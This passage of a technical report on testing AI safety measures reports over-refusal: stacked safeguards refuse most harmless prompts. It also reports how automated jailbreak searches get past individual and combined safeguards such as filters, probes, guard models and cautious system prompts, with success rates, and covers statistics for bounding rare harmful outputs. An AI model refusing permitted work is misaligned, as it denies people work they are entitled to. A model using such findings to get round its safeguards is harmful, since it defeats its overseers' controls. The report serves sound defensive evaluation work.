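| Likelihood filter (blocks improbable text) | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter (blocks odd-looking text) | 74% | 8% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 73% | 26% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Voting over altered copies of the request | 65% | 20% |
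| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often treat as one.

| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each safeguard? | A separate search against each safeguard | Whether any single prompt gets past several safeguards |
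| Do the safeguards fail on the same prompt? | Every safeguard receives the same prompts | Whether a search against the whole system would find other prompts |
| What gets through the complete system? | A search against all the safeguards together | Which safeguards did the work |

Suppose one filter recognises harmful requests only in English and another only in French. An attacker can achieve every harmful goal against either filter alone by using the other language, so searching for attacks on each filter separately would make both look useless. But no English or French prompt gets past both filters, so testing them on the same prompts in those languages would make the pair look perfect. How often attacks succeed against the complete system depends on whether the attacker tries a third language. It would also change if the developer added a step that translated every request into English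 before filtering.

### Attack success compared with the prediction

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately could predict the combined result by counting the requests on which every separate search succeeded. Unlike multiplying the separate success rates, this method accounts for some requests being easier than others. For the six safeguards without the guard model, multiplying gives 14% and counting shared successes gives 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search against all six together, it succeeded 57% of the time.

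| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack improved on its best member by about 7 percentage points, not the predicted 17. The 95% interval for the observed improvement is about 0 to 15 points if we treat the searches as independent.

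Chance in the searches may explain much of the gap between prediction and measurement, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions among the safeguards. Without any safeguard, the search succeeded on 74% of requests, but the results of repeated runs were imperfectly correlated (φ = 0.62), so two runs would both succeed on about 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a predicted rate of 67% and a true rate of 74%, close to the results for the first three pairs in the table. Given the study's estimate of how much the requests vary in difficulty, six unprotected runs would all succeed on just under half of them, close to the 47% predicted for the six-member stack.

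The prediction is too optimistic whether or not the six safeguards interfere with one another, so a developer shouldn't rely on it. But the gap is not good evidence that they do interfere. To find out, a tester could run the search six times with no safeguards, measure the share of requests on which all six runs succeed, and see how far that share falls below the ordinary success rate.

The prediction was also too low on a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. The search succeeded 14.7% of the time with no safeguard and 6.3% of the time with the six-member stack, for which the prediction was 1.3%. With only the best single member, a system prompt, it succeeded 5.3% of the time, so the full stack did no better than that prompt alone.

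On Vicuna, 7 of 300 searches succeeded against all seven safeguards. The prediction was 5, and the guard model alone had allowed 9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the comparison could not show whether the prediction was right. The guard model blocks so much that any method predicting a number near zero would look accurate, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack without it. On Llama-2, none of the 300 searches succeeded against all seven safeguards, and the prediction was one.

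### False refusals that no single safeguard causes

The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. If the safeguards did nothing but block requests, the stack would have refused only the other 60, each of which at least one safeguard had refused alone. Sending harmless prompts doesn't involve searching for attacks, so this gap is stronger evidence that the safeguards interact than the gap in attack success.

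The likely cause is that two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer. The system prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse. The voting safeguard makes four copies of a request, changes about 10% of the characters in each, and returns an answer from the larger group, either the refusals or the other answers. With either safeguard alone, the model might answer a question about killing a frozen computer program. With both, it reads garbled copies of the question under cautious instructions and might refuse most of them, so the vote would return a refusal.

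Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes react to the altered generation. This seems less likely, because they describe the probes as running on the original request before the system prompt or the voting acts. They did not test harmless prompts with only the system prompt and the voting active, which would have shown whether those two safeguards together account for most of the 23 refusals.

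Another 400 prompts were harmless but chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Based on the separate tests, the stack was expected to refuse 90% of them, but it refused 99.5% (398). The model alone refused 16%, so the prompts were difficult but mostly answerable. False refusals also depend on the model behind the safeguards. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that the false refusal rates of two prompt-based defences varied widely between models, so a developer can't rely on a rate measured on someone else's model.

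Measuring both missed attacks and false refusals could change which safeguards a developer deploys. The guard model alone allowed 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards stopped only two more attacks in 300 and more than tripled the false refusals. On this evidence, a developer would deploy only the guard model.

A second automated search complicates this choice. It tried about a thirtieth as many candidates as the first. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and still succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model. The cautious system prompt, which had looked useless before, reduced its success rate to 7%. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not run this search against the assembled stack, so nobody knows how much the guard model and the system prompt together would reduce its success rate.

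### Controls against false readings

Most of the correlation between safeguards' failures arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this difficulty, 71% of the average correlation disappeared. In repeated attacks on the undefended model, the average φ between runs was 0.620, based on three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Leaving out the guard model, φ between any two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded the undefended average, by at most 0.026. Without the undefended runs, these correlations would be easy to misread as strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

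One repetition is not enough for this control. On Llama-2, φ between the first two runs was 0.504, higher than for any pair of safeguards. With a third run, the average φ between runs fell to 0.304, and eight of the 21 safeguard pairs exceeded it. The search succeeded on so few requests that a handful of different outcomes changed the correlation substantially. Testers should use at least three runs and report the correlation for each pair of runs.

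Sending the same prompts to the undefended model also keeps testers from mistaking two defenses that block nothing for two that have the same blind spot. In the test on shared prompts, neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed on whatever the model answered, so they had a φ of 1.000.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (φ = 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but more of those would otherwise have succeeded. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, similarly found that a guard can be responsible for anywhere from none to nearly all of the refusals credited to it.

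Sending attack prompts to the undefended model can also show that a safeguard isn't to blame for a higher success rate. On Llama-2, the search succeeded 50% of the time against the voting safeguard and 15% with no safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed took the prompts found in one of the runs against voting and sent them to the undefended model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the voting safeguard. Most of the difference arose because that search had found stronger prompts. The remaining 11 points could be due to chance.

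### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. When the model judged the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time, so two safeguards that returned identical answers could appear to differ. To prevent this, they collected five judgments of each distinct answer and used the majority verdict wherever that exact answer appeared.

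The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 of them harmful.

Both graders could share a bias, so one of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the safeguard. For most of these answers, the grader had given split verdicts or none. The researcher labelled 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated verdicts. Using the researcher's labels raised attack success by up to 6 points for each safeguard. The φ between unprotected runs became 0.594, and no pair of safeguards that excluded the guard model exceeded it, so the main conclusion about the pairs did not depend on the grader. One person's labels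 are still limited evidence, especially from someone who worked on the study.

The choice of grader can matter more when attacks rarely succeed. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers from two models, and the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The rates from human labels were 4.2% and 5.0%. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the answers, so the range came from the other 112. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5, and its rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only a 5 did. A company with a 1% limit on attack success has to choose both the grader and the cutoff before testing.

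Changing the grader can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a grader based on ChatGPT. If a developer tested the separate safeguards with one grader and the assembled system with another, the difference in results might be due entirely to the change of grader.

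### A procedure for the office assistant

Before running the full set of tests, the company should attack the assistant with all ten mechanisms off and send it the harmless tasks in the same configuration. If almost no attack succeeds, or the model refuses almost everything, there is little room to measure what the mechanisms add. On Llama-2, the undefended model already refused half of the harmless prompts, and the seven-member stack refused all of them. If the company finds the same problem, it needs a harder set of attacks or a more ordinary set of harmless tasks. Otherwise, it can continue with these steps, measuring attack success and false refusals each time:

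1. Test each mechanism alone, with a new search against each one.
2. Test selected pairs, starting with mechanisms that change the prompt or the answer.
3. Send the prompts from every search to every configuration, including the one with all mechanisms off.
4. Test the complete system with a new search against it.
5. Remove each mechanism from the complete system in turn, and search again.

Adding five pairs to the 22 configurations from the earlier specification makes 27. Running each configuration three times on 100 harmful requests would take 8,100 searches. A search typically tried 720 candidates in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, so the total could be nearly six million candidates. The company could avoid most of this work by running new searches only with all mechanisms off, with all of them on, and with each one removed in turn, and using the shared prompts for the other configurations.

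The pairs should include combinations that look useful as well as suspicious ones. Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* and concluded that well-chosen combinations can greatly reduce attack success while making ordinary answers only slightly worse. To limit the number of tests, they first kept the combinations at each stage that did least damage to ordinary answers, then tested those against attacks and combined the best ones across stages. This is a sensible way to find a good stack, but it could discard a mechanism early that would have worked well with one from another stage.

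For the last step, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed only the guard model, which raised attack success from 2% to 57% but lowered false refusals only from 83% to 82%. The guard model therefore provided nearly all the measured protection against the first search, and almost none of the extra refusals depended on it. Removing the system prompt or the voting would probably have reduced false refusals more, but this is a guess because they didn't test either change.

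A test that removes a mechanism also needs to specify what happens to the cases it used to handle. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined a gateway they had built to screen text for AI agents. Using 25,000 prompts, they tested several ways of removing the judgment of one stage, a classifier for borderline cases.

| What replaces the classifier's judgment | Decisions that change |
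|---|---:|
| Stage off, and borderline cases skip its review | 674 |
| Stage off, and borderline cases stay unresolved | 135 |
| Stage off, and the gateway follows its own rule for a missing classifier | 12 |
| Stage on, but its verdict is always "harmless" | 140 |
| Stage on, but its verdict is always "harmful" | 12 |

Most of the hundreds of changed decisions in the top row came from sending the borderline cases along a different route, so a developer who saw only that row would overestimate the classifier's effect. The classifier's verdicts could have changed at most 152 decisions, because the gateway blocked most borderline cases whatever the classifier concluded. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one changed only 16 decisions.

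Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences, and in 16 of them the contribution of parts was measured by removing or isolating them. Their main result comes from one gateway. Removing parts doesn't always give misleading results. In a simulated system built from public classifiers, both methods gave effects of similar size when the stage received a balanced mix of harmful and harmless cases.

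Switching off the office assistant's action judge lets actions run unless another mechanism stops them, but if the judge times out, they go to human review. The company needs to test both cases. It could also keep the judge running and replace every verdict with "allow". This would measure the value of the judge's decisions without changing which actions reach it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers document evidence from attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components", involve third parties and reassess the safeguards regularly. The results on Vicuna suggest that a developer should test both ways. Testing only the components would have missed 23 of the 83 false refusals, and testing only the complete system would not have shown that the guard model provided nearly all the protection.

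### How far the results apply

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small open models that are several years old, using one set of 100 harmful requests and only single-message conversations. They tested the seven safeguards in only one order, and the safeguards might behave differently in another. None of them checked an agent's actions or involved a human reviewer, so the study has no figures for those parts of the office assistant.

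The results also depend on how the thresholds are set. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle-layer probe then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test. A developer who adjusted the thresholds using prompts closer to real use might get far fewer false refusals. Changing the model could have an equally large effect. Lee and colleagues found that the same guardrails appeared to help one model and harm another.

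Other stacks may therefore show similar gaps, but not necessarily of the same size (23 more harmless prompts refused per 100 than the parts refuse, and 10 percentage points more attacks let through than predicted). Mechanisms that change the prompt or the answer are a good place to look for such gaps. The method is also hardest to use on systems with strong safeguards, which are the ones developers most want to release, because even hundreds of searches may succeed too rarely to show whether the whole system is better or worse than its parts predict.

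## Sampling inputs and putting bounds on rare failures

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Llama-2 behind all seven safeguards, none of their 300 searches succeeded. But even if the true attack success rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 74% chance of all 300 searches failing. A tester who has seen no successful attacks can still calculate how high the rate could plausibly be, and so how many tests a safety claim needs.

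### The bound from a test with no failures

Suppose every attack has the same unknown probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 1% for 300 attacks and 0.06% for the office assistant's 5,000 harmful tasks. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

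The bound holds only if the test inputs are drawn at random from the inputs the system will receive in use. Attacks written for a benchmark are not drawn this way, so passing all of them gives no bound on the failure rate after release.

The system also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. Suppose the company finds a failure after 4,000 tasks, retrains the model and then completes 1,000 more without a failure. The bound for the new model is 0.3%, because the first 4,000 tasks tested the old one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a bad repair could make a system less reliable by any amount, so testers cannot assume that the repaired version is at least as good.

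The grading has to be correct too. If the grader recognises only 80% of successful attacks, the tester has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises 0.06% to 0.075%. If the grader never recognises one kind of harm, no number of tests can give a bound for it.

A low failure rate per attempt can still mean many failures once a model is deployed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

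### When some attacks succeed

The same reasoning gives a bound when the test does find failures. The Clopper–Pearson method sets the bound at the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for small counts. These are some bounds for the office assistant's 5,000 harmful tasks.

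| Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.34% |
| 38 | 0.76% | Just under 1% |
| 40 | 0.80% | 1.04% |

In the earlier example, the assistant had an attack success rate of 0.8% and a limit of 1%. With 40 successes in 5,000 attempts, the estimate is within the limit but the upper bound is not. The company would have needed 38 successes or fewer to support its claim at the 95% level.

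For a two-sided interval, the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Ten failures in 10,000 attempts then give an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%, so the upper end is almost four times the lower end.

### The cost of supporting an independence prediction

Two independent checks that each miss 1% of harmful cases should jointly miss at most 1 in 10,000. To support that prediction, a tester needs about 30,000 harmful cases without a joint miss. A third independent check with the same miss rate would lower the predicted rate to one in a million and raise the requirement to about 3 million cases.

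Showing that the prediction is wrong takes far fewer cases. If φ is 0.1, which raises the joint miss rate to about 11 in 10,000, a test of 2,750 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one joint miss.

Even a pair that exactly matches the prediction would usually fail the test, because 30,000 cases would contain three joint misses on average. To have an 80% chance of passing with no joint misses, the pair would need a true rate of about 1 in 134,000. Testers can relax this requirement by running more cases and allowing some joint misses. If the true rate is half the limit, the pair would have about an 80% chance of passing a test of 194,000 cases that allows up to 12 joint misses.

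Testers have to choose the number of cases and the number of joint misses allowed in advance. Allowing one joint miss requires about 47,400 cases. If testers plan for 30,000 cases with no joint misses, find one, and then continue to 47,400, a pair exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its total chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

The office assistant has 45 pairs of mechanisms. If every pair were exactly at the limit and the company tested them separately, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims, here 5% by 45, which keeps the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5% or less. Each pair then needs about 68,000 cases without a joint miss, or about 3.1 million for all 45.

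If every check gives a verdict on every case, the same 68,000 cases can be used for all 45 pairs, which reduces the number of verdicts from 6.1 million to 680,000. The Bonferroni correction remains valid because it doesn't require the 45 results to be independent.

The company could use just 30,000 cases if it made a claim only when none of the 45 pairs had a joint miss. It would not need to correct for testing many pairs, because any single pair with a true rate above the limit would produce a joint miss, and so block the claim, at least 95% of the time. But if every pair had a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should expect 135 joint misses across the pairs, so this plan suits only systems with joint-miss rates far below the limit.

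Reuse saves less for mechanisms that do more than give a verdict. Safety training and the system prompt change the model's answers, so the company would have to run each relevant configuration, but it could use the same inputs. Human reviewers who spent two minutes on each of 68,000 cases would need almost 2,300 hours.

### Sampling from groups

Simple random sampling can waste tests on common, easy inputs. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the inputs into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by each group's share of real use. For example, suppose 95% of harmful requests use plain language and 0.2% of those succeed, while 5% use coded language and 10% of those succeed. The overall rate is

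0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

With 2,000 requests drawn at random, the standard error of this estimate is 0.19 percentage points. Drawing 1,000 from each group instead lowers it to 0.14, which would take about 3,400 requests drawn at random. The weights are essential because the unweighted average of the two groups is 5.1%, more than seven times too high. If the share of coded requests later rises to 20%, the company can update the weights and get a new estimate of 2.2% without running another test.

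Stratified sampling therefore estimates a rate as long as the tester knows the weights. But it can make a result with no failures less informative. If the company finds no failures in either group of 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.28%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 random requests. The bound is higher because the company has tested only 1,000 requests from the group that makes up almost all of its traffic.

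In partition testing, the tester divides inputs into groups expected to behave alike and tries some from each. Software engineers long debated whether this also helps find faults. Duran and Ntafos reported in 1984 that random testing did almost as well in their simulations and could be more efficient, because random inputs take less effort to choose. Hamlet and Taylor expected a clear advantage for partition testing, but in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) they found only a small one in most cases. Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically in 1991 that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse or the same, depending on how the failures are spread over the groups.

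The table shows why, using an invented system that fails on 1% of all inputs and a tester who can run 100 tests.

| Groups and tests | Where the failures are | Chance that random testing finds one | Chance that partition testing finds one |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ten equal groups, 10 tests each | 1% of every group | 63% | 63% |
| Ten equal groups, 10 tests each | 10% of one group | 63% | 65% |
| A hundred equal groups, 1 test each | All of one group | 63% | 100% |
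| Groups with 90% and 10% of inputs, 50 tests each | Only in the larger group | 63% | 43% |

Partition testing is much better than random testing only if some group consists almost entirely of failures. A developer might create such a group by separating requests by language, if a filter cannot read one of the languages. With groups of equal size and the same number of tests in each, partition testing is never worse than random testing. It can be worse if the tester instead concentrates on a small group that turns out to be harmless. Partition testing finds failures, but it estimates a failure rate only if the tester samples randomly within each group and weights each group's result by its share of all requests, which makes it stratified sampling.

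### Counting related prompts

A large test set may contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose the company's 5,000 harmful tasks are 250 basic requests, each written in 20 ways. If the assistant refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the tests are not independent. A common approximation of the effective sample size is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

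where *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between the results of two versions. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 tasks are worth about 476 independent ones, and the bound from zero failures rises from 0.06% to 0.63%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 250. The bound is then 1.2%, so a test with 5,000 tasks and no failures would not support the company's 1% limit.

When a test finds no failures, all the results are the same, so testers cannot estimate ρ from them. The cautious choice is to count only the basic requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 searches on Llama-2 covered 100 basic requests, so this choice raises the upper bound from 1% to 3%.

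This may be too cautious, because rewording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 versions. Versions of the same request can therefore give different results, but they still come from only 309 requests. A tester can estimate a rate from clustered samples if they account for the clusters, preferably by drawing more basic requests instead of more versions of each.

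### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next input. It finds failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but the share of searches that succeed can be much higher or lower than the share of ordinary requests that fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss important ones because it covers the wrong inputs or settles on a result that isn't the worst.

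Importance sampling also makes failures more common during the test, but then corrects the estimate for this. The tester samples from an altered distribution and weights each result by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer from the altered version then counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 tries, the altered version would give about 50 such answers, which add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. In 500 tries on the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

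Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur, while an adaptive search by itself only finds them. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any search method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the importance weights. This is often difficult, because the tester would need to know how likely ordinary users are to write a particular attack and how likely the search was to produce it.

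Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the request fixed and estimating how often the model answers it harmfully. They shift the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then compare the altered model's probabilities with the original's. They also mix the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer, because the weights calculated from these probabilities become erratic if the altered model is too different.

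They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small models, comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Ordinary samples are a weak check on the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison does not show how accurate the method is for rarer failures. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first.

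The grader's errors also matter more as failures become rarer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave each request its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one that the grader called harmful. But a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader can be wrong. A tester using this method should have people check the rare answers that the grader flags.

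For the office assistant, the company could use the same weights to estimate how often a harmful answer also gets past the output classifier. To include the activation probe, the company would also have to run each answer through the original model and apply the probe to that model's internal activity, because the altered model's activity differs.

Importance sampling can also give an answer that looks precise but is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage", which occurs when the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model gives the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in 10 million tries. With 500 samples, the tester will almost certainly see only the first kind and report half the true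 rate. If the second kind did appear once, its weight would be 500, and the estimated failure rate would jump to about 100%.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose a method that samples only from the original, unaltered model. It regularly shifts the remaining sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety tasks. The method needs a way to recognise which partly written answers are likely to become harmful, so it may offer little help with answers that turn harmful without warning.

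### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

Wu and Hilton made an early attempt to estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary sampling to measure. They used three very small models and eight kinds of random text, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,500 model calls.

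In one comparison, importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how often an extreme value should occur. It does not need an example of a failure, so it might still work when a search cannot find one.

The results are less useful for a tester facing an unknown failure rate than they may appear. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not have. Their setup also excluded whole answers, random word choice and text whose tokens depend on one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same setup, points out that the better of Wu and Hilton's two extrapolation methods treats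 two parts of the model's internal activity as independent after removing their correlation. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in much larger models from how the highest probability of failure on any single query rises as the number of queries grows. They first estimate each test query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurs in the test. They then put these probabilities on a transformed scale, fit a line to the ten highest, and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

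For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Negative logarithm for the worst query | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
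|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no failure here, but a deployment with 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were probably very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

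The forecasts were more accurate for some other behaviours. When the researchers varied a model's instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was about 15%. The true values were often fairly high there, which makes large errors on this scale less likely. In a smaller test that counted useful instructions anywhere in an answer, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

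The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. If 1 user in 50,000 uses a completely different kind of attack, a test of 1,000 queries would probably not include it, and the line would not predict it. The line depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

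Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for individual requests to predict the worst case among new queries. Their predictions from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings were accurate for the remaining 70%. They describe splitting the rewordings at random, so most of the 309 requests probably had versions in both parts. The result is therefore better evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new requests.

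### Why feasible testing cannot show extremely low rates

Reliability engineers faced similar limits with aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

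They also explain why redundancy does not solve the problem. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the failures were independent would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low. Testing can therefore disprove independence only when joint failures are common enough to observe.

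Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate using the test results. If an engineer knows almost nothing beforehand and sees no failure in 1,000 hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also pass without one. Likewise, after 5,000 harmful tasks without a failure, the office assistant would have only an even chance of getting through the next 5,000. To expect a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000, the engineer would need to have expected close to a million before the test began.

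Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this limit, because each remaining fault is harder to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A developer's good record adds only modest confidence. If an engineer knows only that all ten of the developer's earlier products met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12.

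These arguments apply only partly to AI. A flight controller runs in real time, whereas a developer can send thousands of requests to a language model at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing could establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. Running the three million test cases needed to show a failure rate below one in a million may therefore be practical. Finding three million realistic and independent harmful requests is harder, and grading the answers by hand at one a minute would take 50,000 hours.

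Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need such extreme reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also used separate safety systems. The company could apply the same principle by removing the office assistant's ability to send payments, rather than trying to show that the assistant makes a wrong payment less than once in a billion requests.

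### Using evidence from before the test

Assessors who accept these arguments that testing alone is not enough can use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much they can claim by adding a limited amount of earlier evidence. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

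The conservative method requires only a partial statement of prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a higher limit, *b*. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise just above *b*. After *n* tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

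odds that the claim is true = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ

The table shows how many failure-free tests the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, depending on how confident they were before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing | Tests needed without a failure |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
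| 95% | 0 |

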